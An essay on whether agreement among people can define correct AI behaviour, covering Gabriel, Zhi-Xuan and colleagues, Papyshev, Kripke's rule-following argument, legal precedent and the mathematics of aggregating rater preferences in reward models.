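Iason Gabriel, another DeepMind researcher, also begins with lasting moral disagreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that developers should look for a fair way of choosing principles, rather than leave each community to its own norms or search for the true moral theory. He doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth. Even someone who had found the truth could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning, so building it into a powerful technology could mean dominating the people who reject it.

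In Gabriel's view, fair agreement gives principles legitimacy, because people then live under ones that they have accepted or would accept. He does not say that agreement makes a principle correct. He holds that people can be mistaken about what they ought to do, so an AI system cannot become ethical just by learning from their choices.

Gabriel discusses three ways to reach agreement. The first is Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are a promising candidate, since some people support them because they consider life sacred and others because they promote welfare. The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what people would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or position in society. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and under some human control, and perhaps to benefit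 the worst-off most. The third is to combine people's views through voting and public discussion.

An overlapping consensus may involve less agreement than it appears to. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but that interpretations of those principles differed widely. Hume noticed the same problem among writers who all recommend virtue but mean different things by it. Companies had written the largest share of the documents reviewed, and few came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America.

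In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) seek agreement only on the standards for a system's particular role, which everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate. In their view, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. A good assistant does not presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person and may refuse to help them harm others.

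This changes the meaning of the labels used in RLHF. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, raters usually judge whether a response is good of its kind, for example whether it is harmless, rather than report what they would personally like. Their labels are therefore information about that standard. If most raters fail to recognise antisemitic tropes, a model trained on the majority's labels will probably cause harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the groups that a harm would affect most, or sometimes letting the strongest objection decide. They warn developers not to confuse a rule for combining labels with the standard the labels are supposed to serve.

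Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat raters' labels as evidence of correct behaviour, but they make a constitutive claim about negotiated standards. These standards get their normative force from a kind of idealised consensus, "the fair and impartial agreement" of suitably placed rational people. If the parties cannot agree, an AI system could follow the norms they would hypothetically agree on. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each party could run its own. Otherwise, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. Hypothetical agreement is the hardest of these options to apply, because what people would agree on depends on their starting positions in the bargaining, and somebody has to decide which starting positions are fair.

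### Judging by results

Papyshev (2025), in *Reversing the logic of generative AI alignment*, argues that developers should start from the effects of AI systems. He compares both RLHF and Constitutional AI to legal formalism, the view that judges deduce the correct verdict from fixed principles. Legal realists objected that terms such as "reasonableness" are too vague to determine a verdict, so judges fall back on their own values. Papyshev argues that raters and developers do the same.

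He proposes that developers study the harm that AI systems have already caused, group the cases into categories of risk and derive principles from those. He notes that the OECD has collected more than 15,000 incidents. His standard is the public interest. He judges whether a policy meets it by observing how the policy affects people's welfare, not by applying a moral principle chosen in advance.

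The comparison with formalism fits Constitutional AI better than RLHF. In RLHF, raters judge one case at a time and a reward model generalises from their verdicts, which is quite close to the inductive method Papyshev recommends. A more serious difficulty is that a developer cannot learn from observation alone which effects are harmful. If a chatbot talks a woman out of opening a bakery, an observer could record the result as a lost business or as a household saved from financial trouble. Papyshev wants far more of the public to take part in alignment, but if they help classify such cases, their agreement becomes part of the standard after all.

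| Proposal | What fixes correct behaviour | Whose agreement counts | When communities differ | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Existing habits of approval and disapproval | A large group of people who are mostly strangers | Each keeps its own norms, and institutions manage the conflict | Constitutive for appropriateness, but not for moral goodness |
| Gabriel | Something other than agreement, since people can be mistaken | Ideally, people from all traditions | Look for principles they can all endorse for their own reasons | Legitimacy only |
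| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Fairly negotiated standards for the system's role | Everyone with a stake in the system | Hypothetical agreement, separate systems or minimal standards | Constitutive for fair agreement, evidential for raters' labels |
| Papyshev | Observed effects on public welfare | The public, as participants | Revise principles as evidence of harm accumulates | Neither, because effects decide |

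### What a developer would do differently

Leibo and colleagues give developers four design principles: give the system more context, let communities customise it, keep updating it from approval and disapproval, and divide authority among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. The provider of the underlying model would keep basic safety limits in place, and others would adapt the model to their own setting. For example, a chatbot discussing a bakery's business plan would start with the revenue shortfall on a forum where small-business owners criticise one another's plans bluntly, but would raise it indirectly where blunt criticism from a stranger is an insult. The chatbot would need to know a good deal about the user to do this, and Leibo and colleagues accept that collecting such data requires strong privacy protections.

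A developer who followed Gabriel would put more effort into written principles and check whether people from different traditions accept them, and still do after seeing them in use. AI companies have tried public consultation on a small scale, including one exercise with about 1,000 Americans that Papyshev criticises as far too narrow.

Under the approach of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the developer would change both what she asks raters and whom she recruits. She might ask which response to the bakery plan a good adviser would give, rather than which one the raters prefer. She might also recruit people who have lost their savings in a failed business.

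Papyshev's developer would find out what happened to people who followed a chatbot's business advice. If many had lost money after the chatbot encouraged them, she would derive a principle about checking the figures first. The weakness of this method is its delay. When people start using AI in a new way, there are no incidents to learn from, so the first users are harmed before she can derive a principle.

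### A community with unjust norms

In a hypothetical country, law and custom give a family's land to the sons. Nearly everyone approves, including most daughters, and people shun any daughter who complains. A woman whose father has just died asks an AI assistant whether it would be wrong to ask her brothers for a share.

If appropriateness were all that mattered for correct AI behaviour, the assistant should tell her that it would be wrong. Leibo and colleagues can reject this conclusion because they distinguish what is appropriate from what is morally good. But then their theory only describes what people in her country expect and leaves open what the assistant should tell her. In the 2025 paper, they add that communities may customise AI only within wider social constraints, and that societies can defend some widely held principles, such as the condemnation of war crimes, as practical protections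 for pluralism. In this case, however, the wider society supports the injustice, so any constraint would have to come from a foreign company or regulator. The theory's main reason for preferring one arrangement to another is that it prevents destructive conflict, and in this family that may well favour the brothers.

Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativism. They argue that the methods by which communities coexist can be studied rigorously even though the communities' norms vary. This is a fair reply to the charge that any norm is acceptable, but it does not help the assistant answer the woman. A commenter on LessWrong raised a similar worry that some practices seem to be moral atrocities even if a community considers them essential to its culture.

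Gabriel deals with the case more directly. He says developers may need to build in constraints against oppressive practices, even ones that a society widely supports. People behind the veil of ignorance would not know whether they would be sons or daughters, so they would hardly choose to leave daughters with nothing. This reasoning sets aside what people in the country actually agree on. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same. A worldwide overlapping consensus could accept such injustices too.

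Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, the daughters are stakeholders, and developers must justify a standard to each of them on grounds that none could reasonably reject. But most daughters in this country accept the custom, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that people's preferences adapt to oppressive surroundings, so an actual negotiation might endorse the custom. A hypothetical negotiation probably would not, but only because calling a daughter's objection "reasonable" already assumes that disinheriting her for being female is unfair. Rawls's description of competent judges is circular in the same way.

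Papyshev could point out that the custom has an observable effect, since it leaves women poor. But an incident database contains only what people choose to report. In this country, an assistant that told daughters to keep quiet would cause few complaints, while one that encouraged them to ask for a share would anger many brothers. Principles derived from those reports would therefore favour telling daughters to keep quiet. An investigator could study the daughters' incomes instead of the complaints, but only if she had already decided that their poverty counts as a harm.

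## Arguments about whether past verdicts settle new cases

Anyone who defines correct AI behaviour by agreement needs past verdicts to bear on new cases, because people keep asking AI systems for things no evaluator has judged. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that past applications of a rule could, by themselves, settle how to apply it next. Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's remarks into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His main example is addition, but the argument applies equally to evaluators' verdicts.

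### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

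All of a person's past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition, because quus is a function that gives the same answers for those sums but gives 5 for 68 + 57. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 and that her memory is perfect. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant addition, and she may cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind in reply.

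She might reply that she learned a general method, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them all. But she has only ever counted heaps of limited size, so the sceptic can give "count" an equally odd meaning. She might instead say that she was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives three problems with this reply. First, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime. Second, she may be disposed to make mistakes. If someone always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19, this reply implies that 28 is correct for whatever he means by "plus". Third, a disposition determines what she would answer, which may differ from what she should answer.

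Wright (2012) separates two questions about rules: how a person can tell which rule she used to follow, and how she can tell what a rule she already understands requires now. Both arise for evaluators. A developer reading old labels may wonder whether the raters were rewarding honesty or bluntness. Even if she knows it was honesty, she may not know what honesty requires of a chatbot playing a liar in a murder mystery.

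### The communal answer

Kripke's solution is to look at the people around the woman. They may say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and if her mistakes are not bizarre. If she answers 5, they correct her, and if she keeps doing it, they stop treating her as someone who can add. This practice is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way.

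Kripke meant this to describe when people may say that somebody means addition, and he denied that it explains what meaning addition consists in. Wright had gone further in a 1980 book, writing that "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet". This is the constitutive claim applied to language. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, quotes the passage, notes that Wright seems to have abandoned the view, and argues against it.

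On a dark night, Boghossian might call a cow a horse if it looked enough like one. 17,000 people like him might do the same, because they have similar eyes and would see the cow in the same bad light. If the community's responses determine what "horse" means, these people have made no mistake, and the word means "horse or cow". The same problem affects almost every word, since people tend to make many of the same mistakes.

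A defender could count only the responses that people give when they are reliable. But then correctness depends on reliability rather than agreement, and the theory could use one speaker's reliable responses instead. Boghossian makes a similar point about Kripke's version. A man who knows he is drunk would not require other people's sums to match his before crediting them with the ability to add. He wants them to agree with him when he adds correctly, which means he wants them to give the correct sum.

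Another option is to define correct use by what people would say in ideal conditions, in which they could not go wrong. Boghossian replies that almost any belief can mislead someone who holds certain other beliefs. A man may mistake a currawong for a magpie because he thinks magpies are the only birds nearby, or because he trusts somebody who told him so. The ideal conditions would have to exclude every such belief, and there are endlessly many. Boghossian is arguing against a theory that explains meaning without using the notion of meaning. A defender of idealised consensus about AI behaviour need not accept that restriction, so she can describe the conditions in ordinary language. But she still has to exclude whatever would mislead the judges, and in a new kind of case she may not know what that is.

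Boghossian still grants the evidential claim that when people reach the same judgement without colluding, others usually have some reason to accept it.

Communities are also finite, so Kripke's point about the limits of one person's dispositions applies to them too. In 1989, Boghossian was not convinced that these limits mattered. Nobody could survive a journey to Alpha Centauri, but he thought we might still know that a traveller who did survive would call the horses there "horses", much as physicists know how an ideal gas would behave although none exists. In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, Boghossian (2015) accepted the objection. He considers numbers so long that a person would die before taking them in. A function that matches addition up to one of these numbers and gives 5 afterwards fits every answer that anyone is able to give. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia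 of Philosophy, he refuses to imagine this limit away because a person might need a brain the size of the universe to handle such numbers. With that brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this does not show that she has the potential to become world champion.

For AI, shared error is the more serious of the two objections. People could read and judge almost anything a user asks a chatbot, including the plan for the subscription bakery, even though they haven't done so.

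### Before anyone has judged

A defender of the constitutive claim can appeal to what a community would say about a case it has not yet judged. If raters would prefer a frank response to the bakery plan, frankness is correct, even though none of them has seen the plan. But people would make mistakes in some of these judgments. The defender could exclude those mistakes by appealing to idealised consensus, which again raises the problem of choosing the conditions for idealising it.

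The alternative is to accept that the case has no correct answer yet. The philosopher George Wilson similarly holds that what we mean by an expression gets settled only over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this view collapses into a form of subjectivism. The same worry applies to the raters, because if nothing is correct until they judge, they cannot judge wrongly, and it is unclear what they should be trying to get right.

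Boghossian rejects the assumption behind this dilemma, arguing that Kripke never shows that meaning has to consist in something else, such as behaviour or dispositions. We can therefore treat facts about what people mean as basic. Kripke called this move desperate because it leaves mysterious how a finite mind could contain the answers to infinitely many sums. Boghossian replies that finding this mysterious is not an argument against the view. If he is right, raters can have a definite standard in mind that covers cases they have never considered, and their verdicts are evidence of it. A developer who has only the verdicts still has the problem that many standards fit them.

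### What preference labels leave open

Suppose a dataset contains many business plans, all from people who have not yet left their jobs, and raters always preferred the response that pointed out the fatal flaw. These labels fit the rule "point out the fatal flaw", but they fit the rule "point out the fatal flaw, unless the user has already resigned, in which case encourage her" equally well. The two rules give different answers only when the user has already resigned, and the dataset contains no such case. Kripke raised the same problem for arithmetic with "quus", an invented function that matches addition for small numbers but not for larger ones. The problem is harder for preference data, because a kind adviser might defend the second rule, while nobody would defend "quus" as a reading of "plus".

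Wittgenstein thought that people extend rules in the same way because they have had similar training, react similarly and live in the same society. In his lectures he imagined a training in which pupils must follow a formula below 100 and may do anything from 100 on, and he remarked that this would be a different mathematics. Philosophers who apply this idea to AI divide the influences on people into psychological, social and cultural ones, and argue that developers should deliberately control for them when building training data. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, which makes quus-like behaviour less likely. But that writing includes both advice that would warn the woman after she resigned and advice that would encourage her.

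Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. They treat the training data as the finite history of use. A model that does well on held-out examples, or even on a selected set of out-of-distribution ones, has only matched another finite set of cases. In their experiments, models trained to add were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

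The sceptic's argument in the plus and quus problem applies equally to people and to a model that adds correctly at every length anyone tests, so it does not predict this collapse, contrary to what Barman and colleagues say. Whether a particular model generalises is an empirical question, and the collapse is evidence about those models. The collapse counts as a failure only because addition determines the right answer for longer numbers. If a reward model preferred warnings before someone resigned and encouragement afterwards, no formula would show whether it had gone wrong.

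Their remark about Kripke's communal answer applies better here. Other people hold a speaker to a rule by correcting her, and they keep doing so as new cases come up. A model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which is "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". A reward model is also frozen unless developers collect new labels.

### Values and missing ground truth

Some alignment researchers argue that values are harder to extend to new cases than beliefs about the world. If an AI system extends an empirical concept badly, its predictions fail, and it can revise the concept or drop it. A system that models the world at the level of atoms might not need the concept of a human being. But nobody wants it to stop valuing human beings for that reason, and if it extended the concept to the wrong things, no measurement would reveal the mistake.

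These researchers use the term "model splintering" for a change in a system's picture of the world so large that goals defined in terms of the old picture are no longer well defined. People have faced a similar problem. For most of history, a person's heart, breathing and brain stopped at about the same time, so "keep the patient alive" had a clear meaning. Ventilators then let a heart keep beating after the brain had stopped for good. Doctors could measure everything about such a patient and still not know whether the instruction applied.

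The argument works even if moral facts exist, because it requires only that developers have no instrument for detecting them. The contrast between values and empirical beliefs is less sharp than it sounds, though. Experience can also give people reason to doubt their values, as when they get what they wanted and regret it. But someone has to decide whether the regret shows that they wanted the wrong thing, and that is another value judgement.

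People could decide each new case themselves, but their feedback is supposed to be trustworthy only when they are informed and uncoerced, and both conditions have to be interpreted in new situations too. A list of the future positions of every atom would be complete but useless, so an AI system would have to summarise, and a summary leaves things out. Whether it should mention the suffering of insects depends on whether insects matter, which may be the question in dispute. Coercion is also hard to define, because a gun to the head is a clear case, but people make most of their decisions under some social or financial pressure. A father whose child was about to die would want the system to tell him to act at once, without stopping to explain, but he would not want it to have arranged the danger.

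The way a case is described can also decide the verdict. Plato is said to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes to have responded by producing a plucked chicken. Anyone who saw the bird would side with Diogenes. But a judge who read only that Diogenes was holding someone by the neck and calling him too stupid to be human would probably side against Diogenes, because the description leaves out that the victim is a chicken. Raters who see only text depend on the description in the same way.

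These arguments suggest that labels and definitions are not enough to settle what a value requires in every case, but they do not show that values cannot be extended well to new cases. People understand an instruction to prevent suffering, for example, and usually apply it sensibly in situations its author never imagined.

### How courts extend precedent

Judges often decide new cases without a complete rule. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes a judge who starts with the statutes, looks for a pattern in earlier decisions and extends it to the facts before her. If several extensions fit the precedents equally well, she chooses between them by considering justice, policy or principle, and gives reasons that later judges can use. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people who make rules for the future cannot know what facts will arise, and that their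 aims are themselves partly indeterminate. A council that bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet may never have considered whether it would allow a silent electric scooter.

Precedent binds judges even when they disagree with it, but not absolutely, and higher courts can overturn decisions on appeal. The legal system therefore does not need to rule out every quus-like reading in advance, as long as someone has the authority to reject such a reading when a lawyer proposes it. In this respect, courts are an organised form of the practice of correction that Kripke described.

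Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that raters applying written principles must sometimes use discretion, because two principles may favour different responses or none may favour either. Legal systems accept discretion only if it is structured, reviewable and justified, but a preference label records only which response won. If a rater prefers a response that is helpful but slightly risky, the label doesn't show whether she weighed the risk or overlooked it. Razeghi recommends recording why one principle took priority, as judges do in their opinions.

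A team at the University of Washington has started to build something closer to case law, according to Caputo, who now works with them. They took legal questions from an online advice forum and from existing case studies, and asked legal experts which response an AI should give and what would change their minds. The experts named features such as the user's location and whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then generated variants of each case that differed in those features, and members of the public judged the responses. When Caputo wrote, nobody had yet trained a model on the results. The method at least gathers direct evidence about which differences between cases matter, which a reward model would otherwise have to infer from ordinary preference pairs.

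The analogy with law has limits. A court has authority to settle what the law is, so its ruling can be legally correct even if it is unjust, but raters have no comparable authority over what is good advice. A later judge can also read a court's stated reasons in unexpected ways. Caputo accepts that judges may rationalise after the fact, so their stated reasons may not be why they ruled as they did. Courts are also slow, whereas an assistant may answer the same new question for thousands of people before anyone reviews the first answer.

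### An assistant that speaks as a dead relative

A man gives an assistant ten years of messages from his late mother and asks it to reply as she would. After a week he asks whether she forgives him for not visiting her in hospital. Her messages contain no answer. Suppose raters have never judged such a request. They have, however, approved of assistants that play historical figures and comfort the bereaved, and disapproved of assistants that pass themselves off as real people.

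On the communal view, we judge a new case by looking at people's existing habits of approval and correction. Suppose a bereaved man asks an AI assistant to write him a letter in the style of the woman he lost. His neighbours might approve of rereading old letters and disapprove of mediums who charge to contact the dead, but have no settled reaction to this request. A survey could find out what they would say, but their answers might depend on whether the question described "a letter in her style" or "a machine pretending to be her". If we conclude that there is no correct answer yet, the assistant cannot get it wrong, even though its reply will affect him tonight.

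The argument about values explains why the old verdicts fit so badly. Impersonation normally deceives someone and uses the name of a person who could object. Here the man knows that he is talking to a program, and his mother cannot object. But after a week of hearing her turns of phrase, he may no longer keep in mind that it is a program, and grief puts pressure on his choice. Watching what happens to him would not settle the matter either. If he still talks to the program every evening a year later, one friend may think it comforts him, while another may think he cannot mourn. On this view, the assistant should first recognise that its usual concepts do not fit, and then ask for human guidance.

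A judge would compare the request with an actor's performance, which the audience knows is a performance, and with a forged letter, which the reader believes the supposed author wrote. She might rule narrowly that the assistant may write in the mother's style but may not tell her son that she forgives him, because he would take this as his mother's testimony and nothing she wrote supports it. Her reason would help with the next case in a way that a label marking one reply as better would not. If his sister asked for their mother's voice to read bedtime stories to a four-year-old, the next judge would know to ask whether the child could tell that it was not her grandmother.

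Of the three approaches, the legal one is the most useful to an assistant that has to reply now. It does not prove that the narrow ruling is right, and another careful judge might allow the words of forgiveness as an obvious fiction that does the man good.

### No answer, or an answer the model misses

Now suppose the assistant, still writing as the mother, tells the man to stop taking his heart medication because it always made her dizzy. This case is as new as the other, but it already has a correct answer, because the advice could kill him. A reward model that gave the reply a high score for its warmth would be wrong.

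The score alone does not show which kind of case it is, and the remedies differ. More labels from people with medical knowledge would help with the medication question. On the forgiveness question, more labels might create an answer instead of finding one, making the first few raters' preferences the rule for every bereaved person who asked.

Disagreement among raters does not reliably separate the two. Raters might split over the medication because half of them did not notice it, and agree about forgiveness because the reply seemed kind at first reading. A developer could point out the facts they missed, have both sides share their reasons, and ask them to judge again. If the split disappears, the question probably had an answer that some raters had overlooked. If it persists, she has grounds for treating the question as open. She could then train the assistant to tell the man that people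 disagree about this and to ask him what he wants from the reply. But the assistant would also have to recognise open questions that no developer had marked, and preference pairs in which one reply always wins do not train it to do that.

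## Mathematical results on combining judgements and extending them

A developer who collects verdicts from several raters has to combine them before a model can extend them to new cases. Mathematicians have studied how to combine verdicts since the eighteenth century, mostly for juries and elections. Research on how a learned score behaves on new cases is more recent, and its results depend on how hard a developer trains a model to raise the score.

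### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out a theorem about how often a majority would be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability of choosing correctly, which is greater than one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

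Suppose five judges have to say whether the bakery plan is viable, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are, which has the probability

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four judges are right. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the same sum gives 41%, and adding judges makes the majority less accurate. A majority of 101 such judges would be right about 16% of the time.

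Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Judges who never speak to one another may still have read the same misleading document, learned the same method or worked in the same noisy room. Suppose that five business plans in six are plainly written, and each judge is right about 80% of those. The rest are polished and hide their losses, and each judge is right about only 20% of them. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right 79% of the time, compared with 84% if their errors were independent. Adding judges cannot raise this above 83%, because a large group will be wrong about nearly every polished plan.

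The mix of cases matters as much as the number of judges. If half of next year's plans were well presented, a group of any size would be right only half the time, even though the judges had not changed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why applying the theorem separately to each kind of plan rarely works, even though the judges are independent once we fix how a plan is presented. To make judges independent, we have to hold fixed everything that influences them all, and in some of the resulting cases they will be wrong more often than right. A later theorem assumes only that judges are competent more often than they are incompetent. It supports the claim that larger groups are more reliable, but not that very large groups are infallible.

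All these theorems presuppose the evidential claim. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option their "main metaphysical assumption". If the majority's verdict were what made a plan viable, every majority would be right by definition, even if its members had voted at random without reading the plan. People who identify correctness with idealised consensus can still use the theorem by treating p as the chance that a rater's quick verdict matches the verdict of ideal judges. But nobody has observed those ideal judges, so it would be hard to find out whether p is above one half.

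### Agreement is not accuracy

Most preference datasets have no answer key, so developers often report how frequently raters agree. Suppose two judges choose independently between two options and each is right with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If they agree 73% of the time, which is close to the rate for InstructGPT's raters, solving for p gives two answers, 84% and 16%. Swapping "right" and "wrong" leaves the rate of agreement unchanged, so we can't tell from agreement alone which answer is true. 84% is usually more plausible, but 16% is a real possibility on questions with a built-in trap, such as the well-presented plans.

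The formula also assumes that the judges are equally accurate. A judge who is right 96% of the time and one who is right 75% of the time also agree 73% of the time. With a third judge, the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to work out each judge's accuracy if their errors are independent. Even then, the rates can't distinguish a set of good judges from a set of bad ones who are wrong as often as the good ones are right.

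When judges share errors, estimates of their accuracy based on agreement are too high. In the example with two kinds of plan, two judges agree on 68% of the plain plans, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They also agree on 68% of the well-presented plans, where they are mostly wrong. A developer who put 68% into the formula would estimate that her judges were right 80% of the time, but the true figure is 70%. She also couldn't use agreement to find the plans they misjudge, because the rate is the same for both kinds.

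For matters of taste, the same numbers have another interpretation. If 84% of people prefer the frank response to the bakery plan, 16% prefer the gentle one and nobody makes a mistake, two people picked at random will agree 73% of the time. Someone who thinks majority taste makes a response correct would say the 16% are wrong, but the data fit equally well with the 16% wanting something different.

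Questions with known answers would help to identify which judges are accurate, though a rater who is good at spotting arithmetic errors may not be good at judging tone.

### When a majority has no favourite

Preference data usually cover more than two responses, and majority preferences among three or more can form a cycle even when no rater makes a mistake. Suppose raters compare the frank response to the bakery plan (A), the gentle one (B) and a third that offers only praise (C). One rater values candour and ranks them A, B, C. Another dislikes bluntness and ranks them B, C, A. A third wants encouragement but prefers frank criticism to gentle criticism, so she ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters therefore prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

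Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each rater is consistent. Condorcet also discovered such cycles.

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts that raters will split evenly on every pair, when they actually split two to one. The cycle also undermines the assumption that lets a reward model predict comparisons nobody has made. A model fitted only to comparisons of A with B and B with C would predict a strong preference for A over C, but most raters prefer C.

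### How a reward model counts votes

Even without a cycle, giving each response a single score can rank one response above another that a majority prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, with three options, each voter gives two points to her favourite, one to her second choice and none to her last. An option's Borda count is proportional to the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over its rivals.

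Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (frank) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B (gentle) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 70% |
| C (only praise) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20% |

Suppose three of five raters rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other options, but B wins the Borda count by 7 to 6 because every rater ranks it above C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes puts B about 0.3 points above A, so the model predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, when only 40% do.

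The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of responses compared equally often, and a model that can give each response any score. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly.

The result depends on C, which nobody ranked first. If the policy had never produced C, raters would have compared only A and B, and A would have won. So a reward model's ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the policy produced during label collection.

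B is arguably the better compromise, because no rater puts it last and two put A last. But this is a serious problem for the constitutive claim, because the same five people, with the same rankings and no mistakes, collectively favour A under majority rule and B under the Borda count. Someone who says that the community's agreement makes a response correct must also say which rule turns its verdicts into an agreement. The verdicts don't settle that, and neither would a vote on the rule, because counting that vote would also require a rule.

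Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also exploit the Borda count. If two of the three raters who favour A falsely ranked B last, B would drop to five points and A would win with six.

### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model sometimes finds the response that is best for people on average. They treat each person's liking for a response as the average liking plus some personal variation. The reward model ranks responses by average liking if that variation has the same distribution for every response, is independent between responses and is not too unusual in shape. They also proved that no method can do this in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison shows which response a person prefers but gives little information about how much it matters to them.

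Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much worse off this can leave users. In their model, each user assigns each response a value between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses according to a Bradley-Terry model based on her own values. A parameter β sets how reliably her choices follow those values. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average value that was possible.

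With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is about 1.08 for β = 1 and about 2.5 for β = 5.

The chatbot for college applicants shows where the loss comes from. Suppose about a fifth of the students need information about grants. They value it at 1 and any other response at 0. The other students value the grant information at 0 and any other response at 0.1. With β = 5, a student in the majority picks another response over the grant information 62% of the time, and a student who needs a grant picks the grant information 99% of the time. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves the probability only about four times as far from 50%. With these group sizes, the two effects cancel, and every pair of responses splits evenly. The grant information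 has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each alternative, but no method can identify it as the more valuable response from these data.

Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. This method looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of responses, that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Among the five raters it would always choose A, and in the cycle it would give each response a third of the time. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high, and it can grow exponentially with β if the policy has to stay close to an earlier version of itself.

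In their example of exponential growth, raters almost always compare responses a and b with a popular response c, and hardly ever with each other. A tiny minority loves b, while everyone else slightly prefers a. The minority's enthusiasm helps b do marginally better than a against c, so b gets the higher score. This is relevant to new cases because a policy that can hardly ever produce c has to choose between a and b using scores that mostly reflect comparisons with c. The example requires the compared responses to come from a very different source than the policy's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

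A developer who knows which groups her users belong to can do better. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an algorithm that achieves the same bound for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. It needs each user's group memberships both in training and in use. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. If the college chatbot had a record of which students needed a grant, it could give each group what it wanted and raise the average value from 0.20 to 0.28.

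Distortion measures a loss of average welfare, not a failure to reach consensus. It requires a common scale on which one student's 1 counts ten times as much as another's 0.1. A defender of majority rule could reject that scale, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But anyone who trains a model on pooled comparisons because it will "give people what they want" is making a claim about welfare, and that claim can be wrong by a large factor.

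### Combining judgements of what is acceptable

A developer could ask raters which responses they consider acceptable instead of which one they prefer. The answers can differ, since a person may find blunt feedback acceptable and still prefer not to receive it.

*The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2026) studies how to combine judgements of this kind, mainly for legal standards such as reasonable conduct. Miller assumes that the options lie on a line, for instance from gentle to blunt, and that each person accepts everything between two cut-off points. Suppose one rater accepts bluntness between 1 and 6, another between 2 and 3, and a third between 4 and 5. Majority rule would allow 2 to 3 and 4 to 5 but forbid everything between 3 and 4. That standard would be absurd, because a response rejected as too blunt could become acceptable by being made blunter.

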